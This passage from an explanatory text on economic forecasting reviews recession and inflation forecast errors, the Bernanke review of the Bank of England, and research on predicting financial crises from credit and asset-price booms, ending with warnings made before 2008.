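False alarms are rare in An and colleagues' data, but forecasters raised a famous one in late 2022. The Fed was raising interest rates quickly to bring down inflation, and most economists expected this to cause a recession. In October, economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal put the chance of a recession within a year at 63 percent on average (NAM, *Recession May Loom, Economists Say*). The same month, two Bloomberg economists published a model estimate of 100 percent (ThinkAdvisor, *Forecast for Recession Within Year Hits 100%*, 2022). In February 2023, 58 percent of 48 business economists surveyed still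 expected a recession that year (Rugaber, *Economists revise U.S. recession forecast*, 2023).

The predicted recession did not come. *Economists Predicted a Recession. So Far They've Been Wrong* reports that the American economy grew 3.1 percent over 2023. Inflation fell without a recession, from a peak of 9.1 percent in June 2022 to 3.4 percent in December 2023 (Wiseman 2024, *Only 25% of business economists say the U.S. will have a recession*).

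A common way to score a probability forecast is to square the difference between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The Wall Street Journal average of 63 percent scores 0.40, and the Bloomberg model's 100 percent scores 1, the worst possible. A forecast equal to the 12 percent base rate would have scored 0.01, though the same forecast for 2009, when there was a recession, would have scored 0.77. A single outcome is enough to show that the 100 percent forecast was a mistake, but not that the 63 percent forecast was.

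How badly forecasters did on 2023 depends on which of their forecasts is used. The Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) asked 38 forecasters, for each quarter of 2023, how likely output was to fall, and the average answers ranged from 44 to 49 percent. But their median forecast for the whole year was growth of 0.7 percent, which would not count as a recession forecast by An and colleagues' method. The median quarterly forecasts implied growth of a little under 1 percent over the four quarters, more than two percentage points below actual growth.

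The forecasts of a 2023 recession fit herding better than the idea that forecasters never dare to predict a recession, since by late 2022 a forecaster who predicted one had plenty of company. Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, was among the few who did not think a recession inevitable, and Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023) quotes her taking "a victory lap". Most of the others reasoned from the 1970s, when high interest rates had brought inflation down by causing mass unemployment. Their forecast was conditional on higher interest rates. The Fed met that condition by raising rates 11 times, but no recession followed.

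A smaller false alarm followed in 2025, when the United States raised tariffs sharply. By May, forecasters had cut their consensus forecast for world growth that year by 0.4 percentage points, but they had reversed the entire cut by December, according to NL4WorldBank's *Economic growth in 2025 has defied the gloomy expectations* (2025). Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed in a poll dated 30 November 2026 most often expected the next American recession to start in 2029 or later, with a collapse in spending on AI as the likeliest cause. Growth forecasts have been a poor guide to the risk of recession in the past, so the date is probably not very reassuring.

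### The inflation that central banks did not expect

Inflation rose sharply in 2021 after years of being low and steady. That August, the Bank of England forecast that British inflation would peak at 4 percent at the end of the year and then fall back towards its 2 percent target. Inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022. The Bank then asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting, and he spent several months interviewing staff and comparing the Bank with its peers.

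Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the other central banks had done about as badly. The table gives the typical size of their errors when forecasting inflation a year ahead. (The measure is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses weigh heavily.)

| Central bank | Typical error, 2015–19 (points) | Typical error, mid-2021 to autumn 2023 (points) |
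|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Norway | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| New Zealand | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| United Kingdom | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| Euro area | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Sweden | 0.4 | 5.0 |

Bernanke leaves the Fed out of this comparison because it times its forecasts differently. He concludes that unusually large errors were "probably inevitable", given the pandemic, the disruption of supply chains and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. So many banks made the same error at the same time, which points to global causes but could also mean that the banks shared a wrong theory. Bernanke allows for this when he writes that any deficiencies belonged to central banks in general, not just the Bank of England.

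He was harsher about the Bank's working methods. Some key software was out of date, and COMPASS, the DSGE model at the centre of its forecasts, had "significant shortcomings". Staff tended to adjust the previous forecast slightly and used their own judgement to work around problems with the models, which may have made them slower to notice that the economy had changed. This is similar to the smoothing that An and colleagues found in growth forecasts. The Bank later tested its own forecasts and found smoothing there too. Past revisions to its forecasts of GDP and unemployment helped to predict the next ones, while for inflation the evidence fell just short of statistical significance.

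### Taking the error apart

The Bank of England now publishes evaluations of its own forecasts, as Bernanke recommended. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) tries to estimate how much of the error came from events that nobody at the Bank could have known about. It uses a "counterfactual", a calculation of what the forecast would have been if staff had known one particular thing in advance.

The forecast of August 2021 took its gas prices from financial markets, where traders were already agreeing prices for later delivery. For the third quarter of 2022, this assumption turned out to be 77 percent too low. To measure the effect, staff replaced the assumed energy prices with the actual ones, and used a model to update the inflation forecast. The total error then splits into two parts:

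actual − forecast = (updated forecast − forecast) + (actual − updated forecast).

The first bracket is the effect of unexpected energy prices, and the second is the rest of the error. In the last quarter of 2022, inflation averaged 10.8 percent, compared with a forecast of about 2.6 percent, an error of 8.2 points. Using actual energy prices raises the forecast by about 4 points, so unexpected energy prices account for about half of the error.

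Other global factors explain most of the rest. The prices that Britain's trading partners charged for their exports rose more than expected, which added almost 1 point by the Bank's usual assumptions. Staff think it added about 2 points more than that, because so many firms faced the same shortages at once and could pass on their costs. But the Bank also raised interest rates by 5.15 points, when markets had expected a rise of 0.45, and this held inflation down somewhat.

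These figures are not equally reliable. For energy, staff used a version of the model that they had since improved with the experience of these same years, so the calculation doesn't show what the Bank would have forecast in 2021 if it had known what gas prices would be. The extra 2 points for export prices are based on which prices rose and by how much, so they describe the episode more than they test an explanation of it. Energy also can't fully explain the forecast errors in other countries. *How We Missed the Recent Inflation Surge* (Koch and Noureldin, 2023) shows that the IMF's forecasters also repeatedly underestimated core inflation, which leaves out food and energy and normally moves slowly.

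The Bank has no such explanation for what happened after the peak. Its two-year-ahead forecasts since mid-2021 have been too low by an average of nearly 2 points for inflation and nearly 3 points for wage growth. Energy prices can't explain these errors, because for much of this period they fell faster than the Bank had assumed, which should have made its inflation forecasts too high. Staff suspect that workers won higher wages to make up for past inflation, and that firms then raised prices again to pay for them. They also think the way people set prices and wages may have changed structurally.

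The Bank's forecasts take energy prices and interest rates as given, and it seems to have missed the peak in inflation mainly because the energy prices it assumed were wrong. Its error about how long inflation would last looks more like a failure to understand how inflation sustains itself. That is more serious for a central bank, which relies on that understanding to set interest rates.

The Bank's errors in forecasting output can be split the same way. In August and November 2022, it forecast a prolonged fall in British GDP that did not happen. Energy prices later fell further than it had assumed, and the government capped household bills. But the Bank now thinks its models also exaggerated how much expensive energy reduces output.

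### Whether anyone else would have done better

The Bank of England tested whether its errors were avoidable by comparing its forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with four alternatives. Two were purely statistical models, one of which predicts each variable only from its own past. The third was COMPASS without human judgement added, and the fourth was the average of outside forecasts. Staff gave the models only the data available at the time.

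None of the four models would have forecast better than the Bank overall. In forecasts a year ahead, the statistical models' inflation errors were 10 to 20 percent larger than the Bank's, while COMPASS was about as accurate as the Bank. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the large errors of recent years.

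This is only a modest defence of the Bank. Two and three years ahead, the model that uses only past inflation did just as well as the Bank. COMPASS on its own had slightly smaller errors than the Bank at those horizons, although the version tested dates from 2025 and its designers already knew the outcomes. The Bank's unemployment forecasts were worse than the simple model's up to a year ahead, partly because the government kept changing the end date of its pandemic job scheme. They were also too high on average at every horizon. An internal review in 2015 had already found a persistent bias in the unemployment forecasts, which was still present ten years later.

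### The dispute over "transitory" inflation

In 2021 economists argued about whether high inflation would pass by itself. Most officials at the Fed and the Bank of England thought it would. They believed that it came from shortages that would end as factories and ports reopened, and that the public's trust that inflation would stay low would keep it from spreading to wages. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*, by the Oxford economists David Hendry and John Muellbauer, attributes the Bank's early mistake to too much faith in these "anchored expectations". Lawrence Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, argued instead that governments had pumped too much money into the economy. He said in June 2022 that unemployment would have to rise to bring inflation down.

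Inflation went much higher and lasted longer than officials had expected. It then fell by more than half in the United States while unemployment stayed low, which Summers had not expected. He told Axios that supply had improved and that the Fed had gained credibility by raising rates more than people expected.

The dispute is hard to score more exactly because "transitory" has no agreed length. A 2021 forecast that inflation would be back near 3 percent within three years would have been about right, but a forecast that it would take six months would have been badly wrong. Central banks also raised interest rates substantially over that period, so nobody can observe whether inflation would have faded without the increases.

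The best-known attempt to separate the causes of inflation afterwards is a model by Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF. It has equations for wages, prices and expected inflation, each of which affects the others. The Bank of England uses a British version by Jonathan Haskel, Josh Martin and Lennart Brandt. Their simulation starts at the end of 2019 and from then on uses real data only for outside causes, such as energy prices, food prices, shortages and the tightness of the labour market. It calculates wages, prices and expected inflation quarter by quarter from those causes and its own earlier results. This method shows how much each cause added to inflation, including its later effects through wages.

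In the model, supply bottlenecks and energy and food prices played a prominent role in British inflation, as did a tight labour market and weak productivity. Bank staff measured the wage-price feedback by running the model with and without the link from prices to wages, and found that it added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. Both accounts are therefore partly right, because most of the early shocks were temporary but they set off a slower process in wages that took longer to fade.

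The decomposition explains the inflation only after the event, because someone using the model in 2021 would have needed to know the energy prices of 2022. It also takes the tight labour market as given, so it doesn't show how much of that tightness government spending caused, which was a large part of the dispute between Summers and his opponents.

### Critics of the Bernanke Review

Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, welcome Bernanke's report but think it does not go far enough. They mainly object that COMPASS and most similar models keep making forecast errors after a location shift, the problem Hendry had described with Mizon. In the Economics Observatory, they give the example of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the British government's official forecasts. For about a decade, it repeatedly and wrongly predicted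 that productivity growth would recover. They calculate that making the same kind of model adapt to recent data would have cut the typical error by 75 percent in the decade after early 2010. They grant that the adapted version would have failed badly in 2020.

Hendry and Muellbauer also think the Bank neglected a useful precedent. When someone challenged it to test its model on the 1970s, which also had a war, an energy crisis and then high inflation, it replied that the period was not relevant. They point to a model of British wages and prices, estimated on about 150 years of data, that captures the surge of 2022 well. Its forecast for 2023 was too high, however, mainly because it was based on 80 percent of the previous year's inflation passing into wage costs, and only 60 percent did. The size of this wage response, which the Bank also had trouble with, was a guess even with so much data.

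DeAnne Julius, a founding member of the committee that sets British interest rates, doubts that better models would fix the Bank of England's forecasts. In *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses by economists who follow the Bank, she points out that other central banks presumably had newer or different models and did no better. She argues that models fitted to past data cannot predict the effect of a new kind of shock, so people have to add their own judgement. She wants the Bank's staff to take over the forecast, as staff do at the European Central Bank and the Fed, so that committee members have more time to talk to people outside the Bank. Jack Meaning of Barclays makes a similar proposal. The committee's nine members vote individually on interest rates but have had to agree on one forecast, and he thinks no single member believes in the result.

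If the Bank's published forecast was a compromise among nine people and rested on interest rates set by the market, its errors are only a rough guide to what any of those economists understood. Jens Larsen, a former Bank official, writes in the same collection that the forecasts were no worse than other people's, so the real problem is that the forecasting process serves decisions and communication badly.

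Bernanke mainly recommends that the Bank publish several scenarios along with its central forecast, such as one in which energy prices stay high and another in which they fall. A policy that works tolerably in all of them may be safer than one that is ideal for a forecast that will probably be wrong. Hendry and Muellbauer accept this only if the Bank first fixes its models. They consider a scenario worse than useless if it comes from a model that is open to Lucas's critique. They recommend checking whether a model's equations held steady through past changes in policy, which they say is relatively easy.

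## Historical data on what precedes financial crises

Growth forecasters try to predict next year's output. Researchers who study financial crises often try to do something easier, which is to measure how often a crisis followed when lending and asset prices rose quickly in the past. This gives them the probability of a crisis rather than its date, so Lucas's argument about traders does not rule out such estimates.

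There have been enough financial crises to estimate roughly how often they occur. Sufi and Taylor (2021), in their research survey *Financial crises*, calculate that one in four peacetime recessions in advanced economies since 1870 came with a financial crisis. Six years after a crisis, output per person was typically 5 to 6 percent below its earlier trend. The base rate has varied by period, and an estimate made in 1972 from postwar data would have been zero. Recessions with a financial crisis began in about 6 percent of country-years between 1870 and 1913, in none between 1946 and 1972, and in 3 percent between 1973 and 2008.

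### Deciding what counts as a crisis

Counting financial crises requires a list of them, but economists have no widely accepted definition of a crisis. Chaudron and de Haan found large and statistically significant differences between three of the most commonly used lists.

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compiled one of the best-known lists of financial crises from historical accounts of bank runs, failures and rescues in 70 countries since 1800. Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor combined several earlier lists and consulted experts on each country to produce a list for 17 advanced economies since 1870. For those 17 countries, Reinhart and Rogoff count 102 crises and Jordà and his colleagues count 90, over slightly different periods. Where the lists' coverage overlaps, only two-thirds of Reinhart and Rogoff's crises have a counterpart in the other list within two years, according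 to Sufi and Taylor. Most disagreements concern the years before the Second World War.

In *Banking Crises without Panics*, Baron, Verner and Xiong (2020) tried to rely less on judgement. They collected bank share prices and dividends for 46 countries back to 1870, many of them by hand from old newspapers. They count a crisis if bank shares fell by more than 30 percent and either one of the country's five largest banks failed or the number of bank failures was more than five above the normal rate. They also count any panic in which creditors suddenly withdrew money from a large part of the banking system. These rules added 27 crises to those on six earlier lists and removed 53.

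Some of the removed crises had probably been listed by mistake. Reinhart and Rogoff list a German crisis in 1977, commenting that "Giro institutions faced problems". Baron and colleagues found no sign of unusual banking trouble in newspapers of the time, and German bank shares had fallen by only 12 percent. Four other sources record no crisis there in 1977, according to a table in Baron's *Identifying Banking Crises*.

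Several lists may include the same crisis only because they all rely on a single source. Reinhart and Rogoff, for example, list a crisis in Italy in 1935. The entry came from a 1991 paper by way of a 2001 list. But Italy's main crisis began in 1930, and by 1935 the state owned nearly all the banks. The only bank that failed that year was one the government had nationalised years earlier and was closing down.

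Hindsight could distort the data more than isolated errors. A historian who knows that a deep recession followed some banking trouble is more likely to call the trouble a crisis, which makes crises look more damaging than they are. Similarly, if historians look harder for crises after famous booms, booms will seem to predict crises better than they do. Using a rule about share prices to identify crises reduces this risk, but Baron and colleagues still needed historical accounts to identify failures and panics.

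### Credit growth as a warning sign

Economists began testing warning signs on large data sets after the banking crises of the 1980s and 1990s. Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart (1999) studied 20 countries, 15 of them developing, and found that lending had typically grown fast before a banking crisis. They thought financial deregulation was an important reason. In a paper published six years before Lehman Brothers failed, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe (2002) examined 34 countries from 1970 to 1999. They found that a crisis seemed more likely when credit had grown quickly for a sustained period and asset prices had risen a lot.

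Schularick and Taylor (2012) used data from 14 advanced economies going back to 1870 to relate the chance of a crisis to the growth of bank lending over the previous five years. When they estimated their model only on data up to the 1980s, it still had significant success in predicting later crises.

Sufi and Taylor give a simple version for 17 countries:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β × (change in credit over five years).

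Here *p* is the chance of a crisis in a given year, and credit is private debt as a percentage of GDP. In this equation, every extra 12 points of credit growth roughly doubles the odds of a crisis. If credit has grown by 5 points, which is the average, the chance of a crisis is about 2.5 percent a year. It is about 5 percent if credit has grown by 17 points, and nearly 10 percent if it has grown by 30, so a crisis in any given year is unlikely even after a very large boom.

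Asset prices improve the estimate. In a 2015 paper, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor found that when an economy was about to enter a recession, a bubble in share or house prices raised by roughly half the chance that the recession would be a financial one. But they counted a price rise as a bubble only if a large fall came later, so nobody could have used their measure as a warning at the time.

### The red zone

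*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using only past growth. It covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and takes its crisis dates from Baron, Verner and Xiong. The sample includes 50 crises, which began in 4 percent of country-years.

A country is in the "business red zone" if, over the past three years, the debt of businesses outside finance has risen by more than about 9 percent of GDP and share prices have risen by more than about 30 percent after inflation. Increases this large are in the top fifth of all country-years for debt and the top third for share prices. A country is in the "household red zone" if, over the same period, household debt has risen by more than 7.6 percent of GDP and house prices have risen by more than about 14 percent after inflation.

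The table gives the percentage of country-years in which a crisis began within the next three years.

| Growth over the past three years | Business debt and share prices | Household debt and house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Debt and prices both in the middle group | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Debt in the middle group, prices in the top third | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| Debt in the top fifth, prices in the middle group | 19.4 | 13.1 |
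| Debt in the top fifth, prices in the top third (red zone) | 45.3 | 36.8 |

The risk of a crisis rose much more when prices and borrowing both grew fast than when only one did. Fast price growth alone added little risk, and fast borrowing alone added some. An equation that treats every increase in credit alike largely misses this difference, which helps explain why earlier estimates found crises only modestly predictable. When Greenwood and colleagues fitted such an equation to their own data, a fairly large increase in credit growth (one standard deviation) raised the three-year chance of a crisis by only about 5 percentage points.

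Greenwood and colleagues put the chance of a crisis within three years at about 40 percent in the red zone and about 7 percent in normal times. Robin Greenwood said in Harvard Magazine's *Predicting Financial Crises* (2021) that the pattern "jumps out at you" without any fancy analysis. The comparison with normal times slightly overstates the red zone's predictive value, because normal times exclude every year in which credit or asset prices were growing fast. Across all country-years, a crisis followed within three years 12 percent of the time, so the risk in the red zone is between three and four times the average.

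Greenwood and colleagues also counted misses and false alarms. They tried a looser "yellow zone" too, in which debt growth is in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds.

| Signal | Country-years with the signal | Crisis followed within three years | Crises that came after a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 75 | 45% | 20 of 50 |
| Household red zone | 114 | 37% | 21 of 44 |
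| Either red zone | 170 | 36% | 32 of 50 |
| Both red zones | 19 | 79% | 7 of 44 |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 20% | 41 of 50 |

A red-zone signal in at least one sector preceded 64 percent of crises, and a yellow-zone signal preceded 82 percent. Of the nine crises without a yellow-zone signal, seven came shortly after an earlier crisis, as in Japan in 1997 and 2001. Too little time had passed for another credit boom, so predicting these relapses probably requires other indicators.

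Crises were usually slow to arrive. Only 13 or 14 percent of red-zone years were followed by a crisis within one year. No country in the business red zone had a severe contraction (a fall in output of 2 percent or more) in the year after the signal, but 40 percent had one within four years. A regulator who waited for the economy to weaken before believing the signal would have lost most of the time available to act.

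The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. The signals of 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms because the crisis did not begin within the three-year limit. Anyone who relied on them would have looked wrong for years, but a regulator who tightened mortgage standards in 2002 would not have been acting on bad information. The share of false alarms therefore somewhat overstates how misleading the red zone is.

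Booms in other countries add to the risk. In one of Greenwood and colleagues' equations, a business red zone at home adds 18 points to the chance of a crisis within three years, and the share of all countries in that zone adds 116 points times the share. In 2001 Israel was the only one of 33 countries in the zone, so its extra risk was

18.3 + 116 × (1/33) ≈ 22 points.

In 2007 nearly a third of countries were in the zone, and the same calculation for Denmark gives 56 points. Germany was far from both red zones that year, but the model's estimate of its risk was 37 percent because of the booms abroad, and it had a crisis in 2008.

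### How far to trust the result

Fifty crises is a small sample, and many of them are not independent of each other. A large group began in 2007 and 2008, in countries whose banks had lent to each other and bought similar securities. The signals also overlap. Denmark was in the business red zone in 2005, 2006 and 2007, which counts as three correct signals for one boom and one crisis. Greenwood and colleagues allow for both kinds of overlap when they calculate statistical significance, and the main results remain significant. The estimates for foreign booms are less certain, because business red zones have spread widely only three times since the 1980s, and household red zones only twice.

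Hindsight is another concern, because Greenwood and colleagues set the thresholds using all the years in their sample, which a regulator in 1990 could not have done. When they recalculated each year's thresholds using only earlier data, the business red zone raised the chance of a crisis by 34 percentage points instead of 38, and the household red zone raised it by 24 instead of 30.

They also repeated the analysis on data ending in 2000 to check whether the 2008 crisis had produced the result. With the original thresholds, the business result barely changed and the household result became stronger. The results were somewhat weaker with the lower thresholds an economist would have calculated in 2000, such as 6.7 percent of GDP for business debt. Using other lists of crises gave broadly similar results.

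These checks can't fully remove hindsight, because the researchers chose their variables after the 2008 crisis had made credit and house prices obvious candidates. It is somewhat reassuring that Borio and Lowe had identified the same combination in 2002, and that in the 1970s the economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger had described crises as the result of credit booms.

In developed countries, the chance of a crisis was about 30 percentage points higher when the household signal was present. In developing countries, the increase was only 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the developing-country sample has just 106 country-years, which is too small to show that household debt is safe there.

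Greenwood and colleagues scored forecasts only through 2012, so they did not test the red zone on later events such as the American bank failures of March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, the first large bank to fail that month, lost money on long-term bonds when interest rates rose, and its depositors then rushed to withdraw their money. The red zone does not measure banks' bond losses or how quickly their depositors might leave. A regulator who watched only credit and asset prices could easily overlook such a bank.

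The study also cannot show that credit booms cause crises. Heavy borrowing may cause them by leaving households and banks unable to survive a fall in prices, but excessive optimism may instead produce both the borrowing and the later losses. In that case, limiting credit would help less than the correlation suggests.

### The case that crises are unpredictable

Several prominent people disagree with Greenwood and colleagues. The economist Gary Gorton describes crises as "sudden, unpredictable events". Tim Geithner, a former US Treasury secretary, wrote that they "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted". Henry Paulson, who was Treasury secretary in 2008, believes that nobody can predict their cause, timing or severity.

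Paulson's claim is compatible with the red-zone study, which estimates only how likely a crisis is within three years. Geithner is also right if "reliably" means that most warnings come true, but a warning can be worth acting on even if most don't. Both men were among the officials in charge during the crisis, and they look better if it was unpredictable.

Gorton's claim is harder to reconcile with the evidence, because most panics seem to follow losses that investors can already see. If panics struck sound banks at random, investors would have little reason to sell bank shares beforehand. But Baron and colleagues had monthly data for 93 crises with a panic, and in 69 of them bank shares had already fallen by 30 percent before the month of the panic. On average, the panic came about seven months after the shares reached that point. American bank shares peaked in January 2007 and were down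 30 percent by February 2008, seven months before the panic that September.

A crash in bank shares gives a later warning than a credit boom and is often a false alarm. Sufi and Taylor note that only 138 of the 269 crashes in Baron and colleagues' data were part of a crisis.

Many investors seem to overlook the danger during a credit boom. In 2017 Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong found that bank shares tend to have low returns after rapid credit growth. If investors had understood the risk, they would have paid less for the shares during the boom and then earned higher returns on average for bearing it. Credit figures are public, so the finding is evidence against Lucas's view that prices already reflect such information.

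Better-informed traders don't correct the mistake, perhaps partly because the signal is too slow to trade on. The United States entered the household red zone in 2002, but bank shares did not peak until 2007. A trader who bet against banks at the first signal could easily have run out of money or clients before the bet paid off, a risk that regulators don't face.

### When a government should act

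The level of risk that justifies government action depends on how much the action costs and how much good it does. For example, a government can require banks to fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money so that they can absorb larger losses. In an example from Greenwood and colleagues, a forceful step of this kind lowers GDP by 1 percent for two years if no crisis was coming, a total cost of 2 percent of one year's GDP. If a crisis was coming, the step reduces the damage by 30 percent.

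They put the total damage from a crisis at 150 percent of a year's GDP. The figure is so high because output usually starts growing again after a crisis but does not return to its old path, so the loss continues for many years. It may be somewhat too high, since output is often unusually strong just before a crisis. If it is right, the step saves 45 percent of a year's GDP when a crisis was coming. With *p* as the chance of a crisis, the step is worth taking if

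*p* × 45 > (1 − *p*) × 2, so *p* > 2/47 ≈ 4.3 percent.

On these figures, a government in the red zone should clearly act. But even the 7 percent chance of a crisis in normal times is above the break-even point. If the protection lasts three years, the government should keep banks' funding requirements high all the time and hardly needs a warning system.

Greenwood and colleagues give a much higher threshold for the same example, advising action once the chance of a crisis within three years passes 31 percent. But 31 percent is the share of all warnings that come true when the alarm is at its best setting. That share averages strong warnings with weak ones, so it is higher than the break-even chance, which is the lowest at which a warning is worth acting on.

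The break-even point is very sensitive to the assumptions, as the next table shows. The table holds the damage from a crisis at 150 percent of GDP and varies the other assumptions.

| Share of the damage that the step prevents | Break-even chance if a false alarm costs 2% of GDP | Break-even chance if a false alarm costs 10% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 18% |
| 10% | 12% | 40% |
| 2% | 40% | 77% |

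The red zone implies a 36 to 45 percent chance of a crisis. That is high enough to justify the measure in three of the six cases and too low in one, while the two cases with a 40 percent threshold are close. Doing nothing in the red zone therefore makes sense only if the available measures are very expensive or nearly useless. Greenwood and colleagues suggest mild measures in the yellow zone and stronger ones in the red.

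Nobody knows which row of the table is realistic. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous estimates of how much damage different measures prevent or how much those measures cost, and the 30 percent in their example is only an illustration. A government can learn from past booms that a crisis has become more likely, but it also needs evidence about what its own measures would do.

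Greenwood and colleagues found that GDP grew at about its usual rate after false alarms, which they take as a hint that acting on a false alarm may cost little. The finding doesn't show this, because it describes what happens after a boom that ends without a crisis, not the cost of restraining such a boom unnecessarily.

Some false alarms may be cases in which a government restrained lending in time to prevent a crisis. Since 2008, many governments have gained powers to tighten bank and mortgage rules during a boom. If they use those powers well, fewer red-zone signals will be followed by a crisis, and the red zone will look like a worse predictor than it did before 2008.

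## What economists, officials and investors said before 2008

Researchers calculated the red-zone figures years after the crisis, so they can't show what anybody thought at the time. Memories are also weak evidence, because people like to recall having been worried, and bankers facing lawsuits had good reason to say they had suspected nothing. Speeches, forecasts, bank reports and property records from before 2008 are safer evidence, because nobody could change them afterwards.

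### Jackson Hole, August 2005

Central bankers and economists meet every summer at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, and in 2005 they reviewed Alan Greenspan's 18 years as chair of the Fed. Rajan (2005), then chief economist of the IMF, asked in *The Greenspan Era* whether modern finance had made the world riskier.

He worried mainly about how investment managers were paid. They earned much more when returns were high and lost only a little when returns were low, so they gained from taking risks that rarely led to losses. In a hypothetical example, a manager insures $100 million of bonds against default for $2 million a year, when the true chance of a total loss is 3 percent a year. The deal loses $1 million a year on average. But it has an 86 percent chance (0.97⁵) of going five years without a default, and during that time the manager seems to earn a steady profit at no risk.

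Rajan also expected managers to copy each other, because a manager who loses money when everyone else does can blame the crash and find another job. Low interest rates would make both habits worse by pushing managers to look for higher returns.

Banks seemed to have got rid of much of their risk by packaging and selling their mortgages. Rajan pointed out that they typically kept the part of each package that takes the first losses, and that they had promised emergency loans to companies that might lose access to other lenders. In the panic of 1998, banks could keep such promises because nervous investors moved money into banks. He was not sure investors would do so again, since banks now relied on the markets to limit their own risks and investors might distrust them in a crisis.

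That is fairly close to what happened two years later. Rajan saw "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown". He gave no date and said nobody would know whether his worries were serious until a shock tested the system.

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Fed, replied the same day in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, which holds that new financial products let institutions spread their risks and so make the whole system more resilient. As evidence, he noted that output and inflation had become much steadier over the previous twenty years, and that large falls in share prices between 2001 and 2003 had not cut off credit. He added that Japan, which had kept its traditional banks, had suffered more from financial trouble than any other industrial economy. He also expected employers to restrain reckless managers,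 and thought central banks might cushion a crisis in markets more easily than one in banks.

Kohn granted that investors could be complacent, but Rajan had already answered much of Kohn's evidence in the speech itself. Steady profits are to be expected while rare risks build up, and the shock of 2001 had hit shares rather than credit. Even twenty years without a crisis would be only weak evidence of safety. The chance of such a run is 82 percent if the annual risk of a crisis is 1 percent and 44 percent if it is 4 percent, so it favours the lower estimate by less than two to one.

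### Twelve people who predicted it

Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, identified twelve people who had predicted the crisis, though many officials said afterwards that nobody had. To be included, forecasters had to have explained their reasoning, traced how a housing slump would lead to a recession, published the prediction themselves beforehand, and given some idea of when it would happen.

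The requirement to give a date excluded Rajan's warning and one from Claudio Borio of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. Borio had written in 2004 that a larger market for selling loans would not necessarily make funding crises less likely, and could conceivably make them more likely. These were two of the most relevant warnings, because a funding crisis brought down Lehman Brothers.

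The twelve included academics, investors, a newsletter writer and a graduate student. Here are six of their forecasts.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dean Baker, American think-tank economist | November 2006: US output will fall 0.7% in 2007 | Output grew about 2%, and a recession began that December |
| Wynne Godley, Levy Economics Institute | April 2007: US growth will slow almost to zero by 2008, then recover towards 3% in 2009–10 | Much worse than forecast |
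| Fred Harrison, British commentator | In a book first published in 2005: the property market will turn in late 2007 or early 2008 | British house prices began to fall in November 2007 |
| Steve Keen, Australian economist | December 2006: Australia will have a recession long before its debt stops rising | Australia had no recession |
| Jakob Madsen, economist in Denmark, later Australia | 2007: Danish house prices will fall by up to 40% | They had fallen 12% by the end of 2008 |
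| Robert Shiller, Yale University | August 2006: "significant risk" of serious financial trouble and possibly a recession | Both happened |

In June 2009, Bezemer supported Keen's forecast by citing official forecasts that Australian output would fall that year. Output grew, so the official forecasters were wrong as well.

Several of the twelve had also been warning for years. Kurt Richebächer, who wrote an investment newsletter, predicted in 2001 that the housing bubble would cause a deep recession in the United States. Baker warned about house prices in 2002 and sold his flat in Washington in May 2004, about eighteen months before prices in his neighbourhood peaked. These warnings came early enough to count as false alarms under a three-year limit, as did the first red-zone signals for the United States.

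### What their models had in common

Bezemer thinks the twelve shared an "accounting" view of the economy, which tracks who owes what to whom. The model Godley published in 1999 has four sectors and more than 60 equations. It records every payment by one sector as a receipt for another, so if a sector spends more than its income, the accounts must show it borrowing or selling assets.

An economy can shrink while debt is still growing. Suppose households earn $100 and borrow $6, so they spend $106. If they earn the same the next year but borrow only $2, their debt still rises, but their spending falls by $4, or nearly 4 percent. The people who would have received that $4 then cut back too. Godley argued from 2000 onwards that American growth depended on households borrowing against rising house prices, and would falter as soon as the borrowing slowed.

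The same accounting is useful for checking other people's forecasts. In January 2007 the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, predicted low inflation and steady growth averaging 2.85 percent for the next few years. Godley and his colleagues argued that this would require households to keep going deeper into debt while the houses securing the debt lost value, which they called "wildly implausible". They could make this objection without knowing when the crisis would start.

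The twelve had less in common than Bezemer suggests. They all worried about debt, but they did not share a model. Only Godley, Keen and Michael Hudson, an American professor, presented explicit accounting models. Harrison relied on an 18-year cycle he had found in two centuries of British property prices, a period that covers only about 11 cycles. Richebächer and the stockbroker Peter Schiff belonged to the Austrian School, which stresses saving and production and distrusts growth based on easy credit.

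The forecasters who gave dates mostly predicted that families would stop borrowing and spending when house prices fell, which is the household-debt explanation of the recession. Several also expected trouble at banks or mortgage lenders, and in August 2006 Nouriel Roubini of New York University wrote that failing subprime lenders might be "the proverbial canary in the mine". But none of the forecasts Bezemer quotes describes a run by overnight lenders, and Bernanke's tests suggest that the panic mattered more than household debt. The people who did describe such a panic beforehand did not say when it would happen.

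### How many prophets luck would produce

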